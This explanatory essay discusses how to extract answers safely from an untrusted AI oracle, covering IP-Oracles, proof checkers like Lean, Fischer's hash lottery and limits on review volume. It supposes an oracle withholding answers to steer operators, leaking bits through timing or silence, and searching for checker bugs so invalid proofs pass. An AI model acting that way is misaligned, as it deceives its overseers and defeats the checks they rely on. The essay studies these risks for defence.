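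*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a LessWrong post, calls this kind of system an NP-Oracle. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning a proof that can be checked quickly. If someone asks whether a school can schedule all its classes without a clash, a working timetable is a certificate. A "no" may have no such certificate, so when the oracle gives no timetable, people can't tell whether none exists or the oracle is withholding one.

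This becomes a serious problem if people want the timetable itself. They could write timetables as strings of zeros and ones and ask whether a working timetable starts with 1. Even if one does, the oracle could stay silent, wait for them to try 0, and then prove that a working timetable starts with 0. By choosing when to stay silent at each digit, it could lead them to whichever working timetable it preferred.

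The post's alternative, the IP-Oracle, has to prove its "no" answers too. It uses interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions an untrusted prover, using random choices the prover can't see. In a standard illustration, a color-blind person holds a red ball and a green one. They put the balls behind their back, flip a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then ask the prover whether they swapped them. A prover who sees two colors is always right. If the balls were the same color, the prover could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

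The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that this method lets a verifier with little computing power check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. People can therefore ask for the shortest certificate and, if several are equally short, the first of these in dictionary order. That leaves only one correct answer, which they can extract digit by digit.

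If the certificate is 1,000 bits long, this takes about 1,000 questions, plus about 10 to find its length. The oracle chooses none of those 1,000 bits. If its operators stop for good the first time it fails to prove an answer, it can only choose where that failure happens, which lets it send about 10 bits.

The post still treats withheld answers as a potentially fatal obstacle, because an oracle could withhold answers to steer people toward questions that suit its plans. It suggests replacing oracles that seem to be doing this, or deciding in advance which question will follow each result. Deciding in advance requires people to think of a workable plan themselves. To keep an oracle from signaling through timing, operators would count a late answer as a refusal and release every result after the same wait.

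Both designs need questions with exact mathematical definitions. The post leaves open how much extra computation the AI would need to produce an interactive proof. An IP-Oracle can't choose a harmful answer over a harmless one, but the only correct answer to a badly written question may be harmful.

### What a bare verdict is worth

Bob agrees that Alice's final design "might actually work" but calls it useless. She suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is provable in ZF. He replies that such a box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own work on AI alignment by only a week or a month, because alignment researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. If the oracle also suggested theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing them.

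Alice's example became real in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. He chose not to publish a draft in ordinary prose, which ran past 250,000 pages. At 300 words per page, an average reader would need about 5,250 hours to read the draft, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

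The next day, without waiting for such a reader, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib, Lean's main library, already stated it, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

Lean's logic is based on type theory instead of ZF, so this isn't quite the verdict Alice wanted, but the difference is small. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites 1997 work that translates between set theory and a similar type theory, with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

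The verdict alone is valuable because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that assume nothing else unproved are now theorems. This answers Bob if he meant that a one-bit verdict has no important uses, but not his narrower point about AI safety, where people often can't yet say what they want proved.

The November case also differed greatly from Alice's box because the proof is public. At 40 characters per line and one bit per character, the proof holds about 680 million bits. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas, and Alpöge plans a full write-up and talks. In his note, he credits Claude with the decisive idea and dates the work from October 6 to November 16. Claude's output was therefore influencing a mathematician for weeks before anyone had a verdict.

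Mathematicians are unlikely to be satisfied with the bit alone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Anyone who learns a technique from the proof and uses it elsewhere is acting on far more than one bit of what the AI wrote. Keeping Alice's design safe would mean destroying the part of the answer that mathematicians want most.

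The checker's verdict also doesn't cover any explanation that comes with the proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the arguments don't correspond. Lean's check establishes the theorem stated in the code, so a person who trusts the prose because of that check is relying on text that no checker has examined.

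### What people still have to check

Someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: no natural numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A mistake in the formal statement could also make a hard theorem trivial to prove, and the checker would correctly output 1.

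Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

Statements can be long, too. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand what the code proves, a person must read about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Reading them at the average speed for prose would take nearly three hours, and checking them would take far longer. Buzzard says the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. That would be weak evidence if the system were an untrustworthy oracle,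 because it could write definitions that made its task easier. In Alice's design, people choose the theorem themselves.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel (the small program that checks each step) and a week-old version of the main outside checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs. De Moura, who created Lean, still thinks a second checker is worthwhile, because an invalid proof then has to get past both. Lawrence Paulson is more skeptical, and writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

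An untrusted oracle makes such bugs more worrying. If two checkers each let through one invalid proof in a million, and their mistakes were unrelated, a random invalid proof would pass both one time in a trillion, but an oracle can search for one that passes both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but the possibility was one reason he developed a better checker.

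Claude wrote that checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision and proved that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that the set theory used in the argument is consistent. This example answers Bob better than the Riemann hypothesis does, because the developers knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and its truth makes the checker's later verdicts more trustworthy, even for people who never read the theorem's proof.

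But people run con-leche, so Claude's output hasn't been limited to a verdict. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof doesn't rule out bugs in the software that turns the checker's code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

A Lean file is a program, so a proof can also do damage before the checker finishes. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, in case the code deleted his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers used an exported list of proof steps that couldn't run any code. A real provability oracle would need the same precaution.

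### Leaving the oracle almost nothing to choose

If people are going to read the oracle's proof or carry out its plan, its operators can instead restrict its choice among acceptable answers. In Fischer's method, from *How to safely use an optimizer*, a randomly chosen hash function assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. The oracle must give an answer that meets the operators' requirements and whose number is 0. A simple program can check the number.

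Let S be the set of acceptable answers, and D the dangerous ones among them. Each answer has a 1 in m chance of drawing 0, so about |S|/m acceptable answers remain. Fischer proves that

P(a dangerous answer remains) ≤ |D| / m

P(no acceptable answer remains) < m / |S|

The first limit comes from adding up the 1/m chances of all the dangerous answers. The method works if m is much larger than the number of dangerous answers but smaller than the number of acceptable ones. The table assumes a trillion acceptable answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

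| m | Acceptable answers left, on average | Oracle's choice (bits) | Chance that a dangerous answer remains | Chance that no acceptable answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 | at most 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | at most 1 in a million | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 3.3 | at most 1 in 100 million | below 1 in 10 |

The answers can still be very long, because the operators' requirements and the lottery determine everything except which of the remaining answers is chosen. Unlike Armstrong and O'Rourke's fixed lists, this method doesn't require people to write the options.

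*Explained simply quantilizers* describes how quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few options, similarly give up some capability for safety. A quantilizer has to make the random choice itself, but Fischer assumes the oracle can't be trusted to do that, so the operators supply the randomness.

The lottery makes the oracle's task harder. If the oracle could only try acceptable answers one at a time, it would need about a billion attempts when m is a billion. A commenter pointed out that people might have to build a stronger system to meet this extra requirement, although the weakest system that could do the job would be safer.

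Nobody knows exactly how to choose m, because nobody can count D or S. If the oracle finds nothing, its operators may be tempted to lower m and try again. Fischer warns that an oracle could be withholding acceptable answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to get through. Running a new lottery each time also adds risk, since 100 draws can make a dangerous answer up to 100 times as likely to appear. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles to catch one that is withholding answers, though they might all adopt the same strategy.

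The lottery's protection depends on dangerous answers being rare. Suppose 1 percent of acceptable answers are dangerous. If 1,000 answers remain, about 10 are dangerous, and the oracle can choose one. Raising m until only one answer remains still leaves a 1 percent risk, because the lottery can stop an oracle from searching for a rare dangerous answer but doesn't reduce the share of answers that are dangerous.

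Gwern objects that ordinary answers are often unsafe, as with the plan that never mentions changing a database's default password. Another commenter compared a technically sound answer to a modern helicopter given to the Wright brothers, who would crash it because they don't know enough to fly it, even though it hasn't been sabotaged. The commenter thought people could reduce this danger by learning how the solution works, which would again take a reader's time.

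The assumption that harmful solutions are rare among correct ones is easier to defend for some tasks than for others. Fischer expects the method to work well against elaborate backdoors in software, because very few correct programs would contain one. He also thinks it could safely give mathematicians who want more than a verdict a formal proof to read, because the oracle would have little room to add anything to the proof for its own purposes.

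### Slowing the flow

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a preprint posted in April, takes a different approach. It limits how much AI output reaches human reviewers, without judging whether any of it is correct. Naito is concerned with patent offices, courts, scientific journals and drug regulators, where AI lets people submit far more than reviewers can properly examine. The condition is

V × L ≤ C_max

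where V is the number of items arriving per unit of time, L is the mental work each one requires, and C_max is the most work the reviewers can do in that time. L includes working out what kind of statement an item makes, judging it and responding to it, so it is more than reading time.

A program estimates L by counting. For a patent application, it might count claims, pages and citations, divide each count by the usual value, and multiply the results. An application with twice the usual number of each would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying makes the score harder to cheat, because an AI that cuts the number of claims may need more pages to explain them.

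Suppose ten patent examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and need two hours for a typical application, so together they can examine 9,000 a year. If 27,000 arrived and they tried to examine them all, they would have only 40 minutes for each. Under Naito's proposal, they would keep to 9,000. The other applications could still get through, but their submitters would have to verify their identity and spend time or effort on each one separately.

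In a simulation with 1,000 sets of assumptions, limits based on several counts worked better than stronger supervision alone in 90.8 percent of cases. The simulation was a simplified model of applicants trying to get their work accepted, so it provides no evidence about an oracle trying to manipulate its reader.

Naito's method directly addresses the problem of unread answers by keeping the volume low enough for people to review each item. But it deliberately places little burden on short submissions. An application with a tenth of the usual claims, pages and citations would get about a thousandth of the usual score, or somewhat more because Naito sets a minimum for each count. A short harmful message would therefore pass easily, and people would still have to recognize the harm.

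Spacing out requests might help a little. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent as requests accumulated. If the number of requests caused the whole decline, spacing them out could keep the rate near 17 percent, but about five in six of the commands would still get through.

Delay helps more when the harm depends on timing. Suppose an oracle leaks one bit per day of a random 50-bit password that the owner changes every week. The recipient learns at most 7 bits before the password changes, which leaves 2^43, or almost nine trillion, possibilities. If the oracle can send all 50 bits in one message, the recipient can use the password right away. Holding that message for an hour helps only if somebody examines it or the password changes during that hour.

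A waiting period between reading and acting gives people a chance to consult someone else, and may let the effect of a persuasive message fade. But the debating experiments measured that fading only after months, and some decisions can't wait, such as whether a dam operator should open the floodgates tonight.

### When a machine carries out the answer

If answers go straight to a machine, a delay gives nobody time to think unless a person is watching and can cancel the action. Limiting the number of actions still restricts the oracle. The trading program that follows an oracle's instructions every second receives about 257,000 bits a day. If it could make only one trade a day, it would receive 11 bits. This limit would prevent a long, coordinated sequence of trades, but a single trade could still be ruinous.

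Fischer's lottery doesn't need a human reader if a program can decide which answers are acceptable. But automation makes repetition a bigger problem. If each answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of allowing something dangerous, and a system acts on 10,000 answers a day, the limits on the separate risks add up to 100 percent after 100 days and no longer guarantee anything. Mistakes that are common among acceptable answers would also take effect before anyone had a chance to notice them.

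A checker protects fully only if the computer acts on nothing but the checker's verdict. Suppose people write a software update, and a computer installs it if the oracle can prove that the update never erases a user's files. The oracle can at most decide whether the update is installed. If the oracle also writes the update, the computer runs whatever code the oracle wrote, and the proof guarantees only that the code won't erase the files, though it might still send them to a stranger.

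An IP-Oracle could remove that freedom by supplying the shortest program that meets the requirements, with ties settled by dictionary order. A machine could then run the program without giving the oracle any choice beyond whether to answer. But the shortest program leaves out anything not required, so if nobody asked for a new database password, the default one would stay.
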